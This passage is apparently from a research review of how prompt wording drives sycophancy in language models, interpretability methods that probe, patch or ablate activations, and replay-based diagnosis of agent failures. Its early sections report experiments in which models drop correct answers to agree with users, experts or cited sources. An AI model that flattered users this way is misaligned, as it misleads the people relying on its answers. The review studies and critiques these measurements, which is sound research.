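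Larger models abandoned right answers less often, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors when the user's opinion was also wrong. Models abandoned 12% of their right answers on the easiest questions and 44% on the hardest, so they apparently rely more on the user when their confidence is lower.

The largest effect came from the prompt "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. The next strongest framing, "An expert in this area said the answer is X", lowered it by 0.16. The "we think" prompt also changes the question to what we think the answer is, so someone can truthfully reply X even when X is wrong. The result therefore does not show that "we think" makes models sycophantic. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the framing may change the task.

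They also tested "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?", which helps separate the two explanations. On the hardest questions, when the stated opinion was correct, the prompt with "we" in both sentences raised accuracy to 0.70, while the mixed "we"/"you" prompt and the ordinary "I think" prompt scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Most of the difference on these questions evidently comes from asking what "we" think.

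Confidence and the source of the opinion also mattered, but claimed expertise, authority over the model and social pressure mattered little. Seo and colleagues measured each group of framings by the gap in accuracy between its most and least accurate framings. For instance, saying "I am an expert in this area" instead of "I am not an expert in this area" changed average accuracy by at most 0.02. This means that models followed an expert's opinion about as often as a non-expert's, not that they ignored both. Groups with more framings also tend to show larger gaps, because a group of five has more chances to include an extreme than a group of two.

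### Nudging a model in opposite directions

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, propose a measure that needs neither a correct answer nor a judge. They add one sentence to a prompt that nudges the model towards an answer, and then replace it with a sentence that nudges the model away. For a question such as "Do video games make kids smarter?", the two sentences might be "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". The score compares how often the model gives the answer under each nudge:

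S = log₁₀ { [P(yes | nudge towards yes) + τ] / [P(yes | nudge away from yes) + τ] }

P is the share of prompts on which the model answers "yes", and τ, set to 0.000001, prevents division by zero. If a model says "yes" to 60% of questions after one nudge and 30% after the other, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means the direction of the nudge makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to move against the nudge.

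The ratio depends on which answer the researchers count. If "yes" answers fall from 90% to 60%, the score is 0.18, but if the researchers count "no" answers, which rise from 10% to 40%, the score is 0.60. The score also becomes very large when a model never gives the counted answer after one of the nudges. Mistral Large 3 has a score of 5.97 in one condition, which is possible only if it never chose the first option when nudged away from it. If it had chosen that option just once in the 500 prompts, the score would have been about 2.7.

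Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models with four sentence forms at three levels of certainty. They drew 500 items from each of three sets: AITA, in which people on Reddit ask whether they behaved badly; LFQA, which asks for the better of two answers; and DebateQA, a set of contested questions. The table shows their published scores for the most certain wording, averaged over the six models.

| Form | Example | AITA | LFQA | DebateQA |
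|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Consider that it is certainly the case. | 0.48 | 2.10 | 0.86 |
| Plain statement | It is certainly the case. | 0.38 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Statement with a tag | It is certainly the case, isn't it? | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Question | Isn't it certainly the case? | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.08 |

They conclude that imperatives are the strongest and most consistent trigger. The averages for the most certain wording are consistent with this, but the imperative beats the plain statement in only 10 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and in only 7 at medium certainty. Its lead on LFQA depends on Mistral's score of 5.97, and without that model the two forms are almost tied.

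Bhalla and Gligorić also report that scores under imperatives rise with every increase in certainty for all models, but their detailed results show this in only 12 of the 18 combinations. Part of that rise may come from the form of the wording rather than its certainty, because only the least certain of the three imperatives ends in "will you?"

### Opinions inside questions

Every form in the SWAY table reveals an opinion, so the table helps with the problem that Dubois and colleagues left open. The same opinion influences models less when it is phrased as a question or with a tag than when it is stated plainly. Asking instead of telling therefore seems to matter even when the prompt reveals what the user thinks.

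Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, makes the opposite comparison by keeping the message a question and changing only the opinion. The experiment tested 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as what to call a cat, and a program counted how often they replied "yes". Adding a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna is the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. The gap between questions and statements in *Ask Don't Tell* probably combines the effects of the message's form and the user's opinion.

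The results for certainty are less consistent. Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew agreement 68% of the time, but "Luna is the better choice, right?" did so only 41% of the time, although "right?" sounds surer. One reason may be that "maybe" weakens the claim, since a model can accept that either name might be better. But the gap was still 21 points for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where that explanation applies less.

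In the SWAY scores for DebateQA, the effect of certainty seems to depend on the form of the sentence and the model. With plain statements, the average score rose from 0.33 at the lowest certainty to 0.77 at the highest. With questions, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, but fell from 0.20 to −0.53 for the three Claude models. Averaging over the models would hide this three-way interaction. The wording of the questions also changed with the level of certainty, from "Might it be the case?" to "Isn't it certainly the case?", so certainty may not be the only cause.

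An effect can thus differ between models in direction as well as size, as Parikh's results for "right?" also show. In most families, older models agreed slightly more after "right?" than after a neutral question, while newer ones agreed less. The newer models still agreed more when the user stated a preference without adding "right?", so the drop was not a response to opinions in general.

### Why claimed expertise matters in some experiments

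Dubois and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, and Bhalla and Gligorić each single out a different trigger, mostly because they tested different ones. Only Seo and colleagues tried "we", for example, and only Bhalla and Gligorić tried imperatives. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, every prompt that contains an opinion also asks the model what it or "we" think, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of asking instead of telling.

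The finding that claimed expertise matters little conflicts with earlier work. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because earlier studies often used disputable questions, whereas theirs had a single correct answer. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, provide evidence against this explanation. They gave three small open models factual questions from US medical licensing exams, with a hint that a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong answer. Accuracy fell from roughly 60% without a hint to between 15% and 34%. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

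Grading does not explain the conflict either, because both teams scored answers without a judge. The choice of models cannot fully explain it, since both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B. The wording is a more likely explanation. In one experiment the user claims to be an expert, while in the other the expert is someone else, who also has a recognised qualification. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise found that a user's own claims of expertise had a negligible effect. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models may discount such claims because anyone can make them.

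*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared the two kinds of authority using the same trivia questions and wrong answers. It attributed each wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source changed more answers than the user did in most of the eight models. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers with either. The test does not fully isolate the kind of authority, because the source was "verified" while the expert user was only "pretty sure", so the two also differed in certainty.

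Seo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since quoting an expert influenced models far more than the user's own expertise did. A factorial experiment could test it directly by crossing expertise with whether the opinion is the user's or someone else's. Seo and colleagues' prompts already include approximate versions of all four combinations: a user who is an expert, a user who is not, a friend who is an expert and a friend with no stated expertise. But they analyse expertise and outside sources as separate groups and do not report the interaction.

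The advantage of the first person in *Ask Don't Tell* does not contradict these results, because "I believe" and "the user believes" both attribute the opinion to the user, while Kumar and Chopra changed whose opinion it was.

### Judges and string matching

As judges in *Ask Don't Tell*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5. The difference was 1.44 on the scale of the coefficients above, more than the gap between statements and convictions. This matters for the comparison of wordings only if a judge reacted to the wording itself. The experiments of Parikh and of Bhalla and Gligorić used no judge and still found effects of stating an opinion and of asking instead of telling, so the judges probably did not create the whole difference between wordings.

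Matching answers against a reference can also produce scoring errors. The question of what sort of creature a water moccasin is had one of the highest rates of models switching from a right to a wrong answer, at 84.4%. For questions like this, the opinion that Seo and colleagues labelled as wrong sometimes named a broader or narrower category than the reference answer. A water moccasin is a snake, a reptile and a viper, so a model that adopted the user's suggestion could give a true answer and still be marked wrong.

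### Controls for wording

None of the three main experiments includes a placebo edit. This is a common weakness. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that some popular tests do not distinguish sycophancy from ordinary sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

Seo and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of models' sensitivity to rewording. When the user's opinion was correct, models still replaced 4.5% of their right answers with wrong ones. Agreement with the user cannot explain those changes. Random sampling cannot either, because the models always chose their most probable token. The true effect of rewording is probably larger than 4.5%, since a correct opinion also encourages a model to keep its right answer. Still, models replaced right answers more than four times as often when the user's opinion was wrong.

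In SWAY, both versions of a prompt contain an added sentence and differ mainly in the word "not", so any effect of simply adding a sentence should largely cancel out. But there is no neutral version, so the score does not show which of the two nudges changed the answers. *Ask Don't Tell* uses the same few phrases across all 40 questions, and its framing experiment does not show whether other phrases with the same meaning would produce the same scores.

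Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, reworded some of the social cues they tested on nine open models. Asking for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points in the original wording and by an average of 20 in two paraphrases. Expressing distress lowered agreement by 0.8 points in the original wording but raised it by 1.4 in the paraphrases, so it had no dependable effect on these statements. Kumar and Chopra's placebo was a factual note in the same format as their source endorsements. It changed at most 2.9% of answers, while the verified source's endorsement changed between 45% and 88% in seven of the eight models.

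The neutral prompt should be checked as carefully as the edited one. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "correct?", the models responded in much the same way, but the measured effect of "right?" varied with the neutral question. It lowered agreement by 7 points relative to "Is Luna the better choice?", which drew agreement 48% of the time. When the messages asked about "going with" Luna, it lowered agreement by 17 points from 71%, and when they named both options, by only 1 point from 31%. The drop looked largest where the neutral question drew the most agreement. Comparing "right?" directly with "maybe?" avoids the neutral question, and that gap was between 21 and 30 points in all three wordings.

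## Intervening on the model's internal activations

When a model recommends walking to the car wash, its activations may not represent the constraint that the car has to be there, or they may represent it without the answer depending on it. Stating the constraint in the prompt corrects many such errors, which is consistent with both explanations. Researchers can distinguish between them by looking for the constraint in the model's activations, then changing those activations and checking whether the answer changes.

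### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates every list. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Attention heads in each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

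A linear probe tests whether a hidden state contains a given piece of information.

1. Collect two kinds of prompts, such as some where a constraint applies and some where it does not.
2. Run the model on them and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Find a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that is high for one kind of prompt and low for the other.
4. Check how well this sum separates prompts that played no part in choosing the weights.

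Probing observes hidden states without changing them, so an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Hidden states contain information about many properties of a prompt, such as its language and length, and a probe can detect these whether or not they affect the answer.

Activation patching is an intervention.

1. Run the model on one prompt, the donor, and save an activation.
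2. Run it on another prompt, the recipient, and put the saved activation in place of the recipient's own.
3. Compare the recipient's score with and without the replacement.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect as

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here x is the recipient prompt, a is the activation, a′ is its value in the donor run and m is the score. In one of their examples, the recipient is "The teacher", the donor is "The teachers", and m is log p(are) − log p(is). If the model uses an activation to determine whether the noun is plural, patching that activation should raise the score. Internal ablation uses the same formula, but sets a′ to zero or another fixed value instead of taking it from a donor run.

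### Four conditions for using a constraint

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, combined probes and patching to study hidden constraints. For each of 100 scenarios from HOB, they wrote the same four versions as in CORE-100. They tested four conditions on two open models, with thresholds set in advance. To test the last condition, repair, they copied the final token's hidden state from the run on the Explicit version, which states the constraint, into the run on the Active or Removed version.

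| Condition | Measure | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of a probe that separates Active from Removed prompts | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Gap in the probe's accuracy between the two versions | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's output and the log-odds score | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
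| Repair, Active | Change in the score after patching | Above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, Removed | Change in the score after patching | At most 1 nat either way | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The log-odds score compares the correct answer with the one the misleading cue suggests. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, so an increase of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590.

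Li and colleagues conclude that both models represent the constraint but do not reliably pass it on to the decision. They call GPT-OSS-20B a textbook routing failure because the probe finds the constraint but patching has no effect. They also attribute a related fault to seven models that over-activate, but they did not probe or patch any of them.

The evidence for knowledge is weaker than the probe's accuracies suggest. HOB's rewritten prompts often changed much more than the constraint. If the Removed prompts in this study also did, the probe could have distinguished the versions partly by their wording. The probe was already 82% accurate at layer 2 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the model has probably done little reasoning about constraints.

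The routing measure is also doubtful, since the correlation is lower in the model that patching changed than in the one it did not. A low correlation also may not indicate a fault. If a high score always means the right answer for that version, a perfect model would score high whether or not the constraint applies, and the correlation with the probe could be close to zero. The paper does not specify how it scores the Removed versions. It also says that both models stay below the threshold at every layer, but the highest value for GPT-OSS-20B is 0.302.

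The result for Qwen3-14B is good evidence that the copied state influences the answer. It is less clear whether information about the constraint causes this effect, because a final hidden state may also contain the answer the model is about to give. Copying states from other scenarios would help to separate these explanations. The paper mentions such a control but reports no results from it. Qwen3-14B also favoured the correct answer before patching, by 1.40 nats on average, and the paper does not report how many wrong answers patching corrected.

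### What a failed patch shows

The failed patch in GPT-OSS-20B shows only that replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 20 did not change the score. The probe was equally accurate at layer 7, where the researchers did not try patching. They acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed.

Other tokens can also supply the information that the patch was meant to change. Hu and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in ways that turned some right answers wrong. In Qwen3-32B, they swapped the last token's state at layer 52 between the original and rewritten questions. Two layers later, the resulting difference still deviated from the natural one by about 48% of its size, because the rest of the prompt had not changed.

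The donor activations may also have contained nothing useful to transfer. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons in writing before it answers, so it may not yet have formed a preference between the two options by the end of the prompt. Before patching, it averaged only 0.49 on Active prompts and 0.05 on Removed ones. If it scored just as low on the Explicit prompts, even a perfect transfer would have changed little. Reporting that score and repeating the patch at other layers and tokens would show whether there is a routing fault, and if so where.

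### Blocking a false answer inside the model

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used internal ablation to study errors caused by false statements in the prompt. They tested Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood worded in five ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly, and 18 of those 29 prompts assumed the falsehood while asking about something else, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France.

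To see whether the correct answer was present internally, the researchers used a lens, a method that translates a hidden state into scores for words. In 25 of the 29 cases, the correct word ranked among the top ten in at least one of the layers they examined. The lens also gives each word a direction, meaning a pattern of numbers in the hidden state that favours the word. For these 25 prompts, they removed the false word's direction from every token's hidden state in layers 19 to 29:

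h ← h − (h · v) v

Here h is the hidden state, v is the word's direction scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how strongly the direction is present. The model then wrote a new answer. The controls removed other directions in the same way.

| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Correct word | 12 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
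| Unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Direction used by a probe | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Two people graded the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. A program checked the other answers for the correct word. The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of this kind would have corrected the answers. Removing the false word's direction also made three answers worse. With only 25 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of answers corrected runs from 27% to 63%.

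The intervention seems to work by preventing the model from writing a particular word. When Davide and Collovà removed the correct word's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the word disappeared from 99 answers, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction. After the correct word's direction was removed, one answer attributed the Mona Lisa to an artist "named Italian painter". The 11 corrections therefore show that the model could often give the right answer once the intervention blocked the wrong one. Using the method as a defence would require knowing the false word in advance.

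In the last row of the table, removing a probe's direction corrected no errors, although the probe separated true from false statements with 77% accuracy. Davide and Collovà take this as proof that information a probe can read need not control the answer. That is true in general, but the comparison does not establish it for this probe. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, while the ablation covered layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was about 61%. Earlier layers may already have passed the information on in another form.

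### Replacement values and compensation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original activation. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement can do harm by removing information the model needed, which they call deletion, or by adding misleading information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement makes the input look like a different one or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relies on the component. The same problem arose when researchers deleted words from prompts or pixels from images.

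To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x with A = a), M(x))]

A is the component, M(x) is the intact model's output, and L measures how far the new output differs from it. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt. The researchers find a* by gradient descent, starting from the component's average value.

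They compared replacement values on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average value and 18% as much as a value from a random other prompt. The best constant does the least damage by definition, but the size of the gap shows that the usual replacements can greatly exaggerate a component's importance.

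Ablation can understate a component's role when other components compensate for its loss. If two attention heads supply the same information, ablating either one may change nothing. Later layers can also respond differently once an earlier component is missing. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part, and researchers may have to ablate components in groups to find out.

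### Attention heads that react to irrelevant text

Kukreja and colleagues looked for the parts of a model through which irrelevant text lowers accuracy. When the prompt contained irrelevant text, they replaced the outputs of all middle-layer attention heads at the last token with those from a run without the text. This restored 41% to 90% of the score that the correct answer had lost, depending on the model and the text's length. But when the added text stated the answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the text's benefit.

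They then searched for individual heads that do harm, using the score

s(h) = average of a_h × max(0, c_h without the text − c_h with the text)

Here a_h is the share of head h's attention at the last token that goes to the irrelevant text, and c_h is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer. A head scores high if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the correct answer when that text is present. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

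In the example given earlier, a sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany. Kukreja and colleagues split the output of each of these heads by source and found that the correct answer lost support because the heads took less from the question itself. The part of the output that came from the irrelevant text promoted words related to computers but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer.

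This suggested a more selective intervention, which stops the intrusion heads at the last token from attending to the added text. If P is the part of a head's output that comes from that text and U is the rest, then

original output = P + U

masked output = U / (1 − a_h)

The division appears because a head's attention always adds up to 1, so the blocked share goes to the remaining tokens. If 40% of a head's attention was on the irrelevant text, masking removes P and makes U two thirds larger. Experiments that made the two changes separately showed that removing P causes most of the fall in distractor-related words, while enlarging U adds support for the correct answer.

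The researchers used simple factual prompts to choose about ten heads in each of four open models, leaving out heads that also retrieve useful information. They then masked the same heads on four other tasks. The table shows what share of the accuracy lost to distractors each intervention recovered.

| Task | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked, including dual-use heads | Last state copied from a clean run |
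|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic, irrelevant quantities) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic, one irrelevant sentence) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions over several passages) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical abstracts) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |

If distractors lower accuracy from 60% to 40%, for example, recovering 57% of the loss brings it back to about 51%. Masking more heads helped less, apparently because some of the additional heads also attend to useful text. The patch in the last column copies the hidden state from a run without distractors at every step of the answer, so its high figures may largely come from transferring that run's answer. A value above 100% means the patched model did better than the unpatched model did on the clean prompts.

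The ten-head mask does not need a clean run, and it largely preserved the benefit of helpful text in the factual prompts. A developer would still have to specify which tokens are context, because the mask does not determine what is relevant. The tests were also limited to base models of about 7 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2024, with no training as chat assistants.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

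Marks and colleagues used internal ablation as a defence against a misleading cue in the training data. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies from Bias in Bios, but included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They used a balanced test set, with men and women in both professions, to determine whether the classifiers had learned gender or profession.

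A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns, called latents, drawn from a large set. Many latents correspond to something people can recognise, such as language typical of women's biographies. The defence, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Estimate the effect of setting each latent to zero, and keep those that most influence the classifier.
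2. Have a person inspect these latents and mark the ones irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the marked latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the final classification step on the original biased data, with those latents still at zero.

The person marked 55 of 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. "Gender" in the table is how often the classifier's output matches the subject's gender, so 50% means the output no longer depends on gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

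| Model | Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| | Random latents removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| | SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| | SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| | Random latents removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
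| | SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| | SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| | Trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

SHIFT almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender in both models, and with retraining it came close to matching a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect, which supports the claim that the chosen latents carried the gender cue. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the chosen latents also removed information that the classifier needed. Retraining restored its accuracy without bringing back the dependence on gender, even though the retraining data still contained the original confounding.

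Concept bottleneck probing, an alternative that classifies texts using only how strongly each one relates to a set of concepts, scored 90.2% for profession on Gemma-2-2B, better than SHIFT when SHIFT was used without retraining. SHIFT also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model and a person to judge the latents. The experiment tested SHIFT only where gender is irrelevant. The same ablation could cause errors in tasks that depend on gender, such as answering some medical questions, so paired scoring would have to include both kinds of task.

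### Looking for one correction that fits many errors

SHIFT can remove the same latents from every biography because the unwanted cue is always the same. Errors caused by rewording may not share a single cue. Hu and colleagues computed a separate correction for each failed rewrite by subtracting the activation on the rewritten question from the activation on the original. In 72 failures of Qwen3-32B, adding half of this correction to the last token's state at layer 54 restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% for random changes of the same size.

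In a later experiment with new questions, they corrected only the output of the attention heads at that layer. This repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes repaired none. An earlier test had averaged the effect over all rewrites, including those the model still answered correctly, and found no clear benefit for any of the three kinds of rewrite. One reason is that some rewrites had made the correct answer more probable, and moving the activation back towards the original undid that gain.

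The researchers tested whether a correction for one question also works on others. They varied the order of the answer options and applied corrections taken from other questions whose correct answer had the same letter. Each question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures (43%), corrections from other questions worked in 10 of 148 attempts (7%), and random changes never worked. The failures also depended on the order of the options. Of 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one of the four orders and none did so in all four.

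The corrections are partly related. In Gemma 4 31B, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.47 within the same kind of rewrite and 0.34 between different kinds. But this overlap has not yielded a single direction that repairs many errors, and the researchers did not test whether one unchanged correction works across different option orders. The repairs help to explain the errors but are not a usable defence. They all depend on activations from the original question, and a developer who had the original wording could give it to the model instead.

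## Changing one step of an agent's run and rerunning it

When an agent fails at a task, the step that visibly goes wrong may be a consequence of an earlier mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, give the example of an agent that made a wrong click at step 12 of a web task, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent later steps trying and failing to recover. A developer reading the log may notice the failed recovery attempts first, because the wrong click can look reasonable at the time.

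Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step where a correct action would have made the run succeed. A log records only what happened, so a developer who picks a step by reading the log has a hypothesis, which can be tested by correcting that step and rerunning the agent from there.

### How well models find the step from the log

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles share a task. Human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Language models that read only the logs identified the agent with at most 53.5% accuracy and the step with at most 14.2%.

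Better prompts and methods have since raised step accuracy. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) increased GPT-4o's step accuracy on one part of the dataset from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and repeating the annotators' guidelines. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a model's internal activations to score each step, and report 48% and 34% on the two parts of the dataset.

The annotators' labels are also hypotheses. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases and found the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In others, one agent gave an impossible instruction and another did something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

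### DoVer's four stages

Ma and colleagues therefore test each diagnosis by changing the run.

1. **Split the log.** A language model finds the points where the agents made a new plan. Each plan and the steps that follow it form one attempt.
2. **Propose a culprit.** For each attempt, the model names a step, an agent and a reason for the failure.
3. **Write an edit.** The model turns this hypothesis into a new plan or a new instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others.
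4. **Replay and compare.** The system restores the state before the suspected step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress, and partially validated if they make some progress but succeed in fewer than two runs. The remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit.

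| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty (general assistance) | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (arithmetic) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

On the first three sets, DoVer validated 49 of 234 hypotheses, refuted 46 and left 123 inconclusive. One refuted hypothesis blamed an agent for not finding a data file that it had already opened. The agent followed the instruction to open the file and still failed. In one inconclusive case, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for scrolling. Ma and colleagues then added one and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could repair three of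 the inconclusive cases.

DoVer can refute a correct diagnosis if the run contains a second error that alone makes it fail. It can also validate a wrong diagnosis, because the agents might have succeeded on another try without the edit. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, neither of which repaired any of 26 failed GAIA cases. But both methods start from the end of the run, so they do not show how often the agents would succeed if they resumed from the suspected step without the edit. If they succeeded 30% of the time, an edit with no effect would still pass the two-out-of-three test in 22% of cases.

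### Letting the agent choose again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses reruns without an edit to locate the decisive step. The method keeps every action before step k as it was. The same model then chooses the action at step k again from the same context and continues to the end. Because the choice involves chance, Shah repeats this many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For a failed run whose outcomes are simply good or bad, the effect is

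effect of step k = 1 − P(bad outcome | the agent chooses step k again)

Every step after k also runs again, giving the agent another chance to avoid the real mistake later, so a harmless early step will seem important. Shah therefore selects the point of commitment, which is the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero.

In an invented example, a customer-service agent opens an order, chooses an outdated refund policy, calculates the refund and sends it. Each time it chooses a policy, it has a 40% chance of picking the current one. It gets the refund right 90% of the time with the current policy and never with the outdated one. The table gives the success rate after three kinds of rerun.

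| Step | Agent chooses again | Original action repeated | Edited action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the order | 36% | 36% | 36% (find the same order another way) |
| 2. Choose the policy | 36% | 0% | 90% (use the current policy) |
| 3. Calculate the refund | 0% | 0% | 0% (check the arithmetic) |
| 4. Send the refund | 0% | 0% | 100% (send the correct amount) |

When the agent chooses again, steps 1 and 2 have the same success rate, and Shah's rule correctly selects step 2. The edit to step 1 has no effect, since it repairs 36% of failures but repeating the original action does just as well. The edit to step 2 raises the success rate from 0% to 90%. The edit to step 4 does even better because it supplies the correct amount, although the agent's mistake was at step 2.

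Letting the agent choose again can reveal a mistake only if the agent sometimes avoids it. If this agent always chose the outdated policy, every figure in the first column would be zero, yet the edit to step 2 would still work. The point of commitment also depends on the number of reruns. If the agent occasionally notices the outdated policy while calculating the refund, enough reruns will make this small chance of recovery statistically significant, and the rule will select step 3 instead. Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

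### Comparing an edit with the original action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the comparison from the example into their score:

effect of an edit = success rate after the edit − success rate after repeating the original action

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read the whole run and replaced one action. The original agent then continued five times with the new action and five times with the old one. The reruns with the old action serve as a placebo, since they include everything about restarting the agent except the edit. Edits by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

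Repeating the original action led to success only 3.5% of the time on average, but the researchers had selected runs where it rarely worked. They required the agent to fail at least two of three attempts at the task, and only 78 of 124 failed runs entered the next stage. They then kept only failures where repeating the action worked at most 20% of the time. Canale and Soulis cite a different dataset in which reruns without guidance repaired 6.9% of failures. The baseline is evidently small in some settings, but a developer cannot assume that it is small everywhere.

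Their test also prevents the diagnosing model from passing the agent a plan, because the model can replace only a single action and the system deletes any free-text explanation. The model could still supply a correct refund amount. Canale and Soulis therefore treat a high score as evidence that the repair was effective, not necessarily that it was made at the earliest cause. Late repairs often failed, however. When they forced a strong model to edit the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

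A model that is good at diagnosing failures afterwards may not be good at preventing them. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five at preventing failures.

### Minimal repairs

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest edit that turns a failure into a success. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three corrected versions. The step counts as responsible if at least one of these versions leads to success. CausalFlow keeps the successful version closest to the original, measured by how many tokens match at the same position, with a penalty for a difference in length.

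| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | Similarity to the original step | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | 0.87 | Predicted outcome |
| MBPP (programming) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | 0.82 | Code run on test cases |
| SealQA Hard (web search) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | 0.79 | Predicted outcome |
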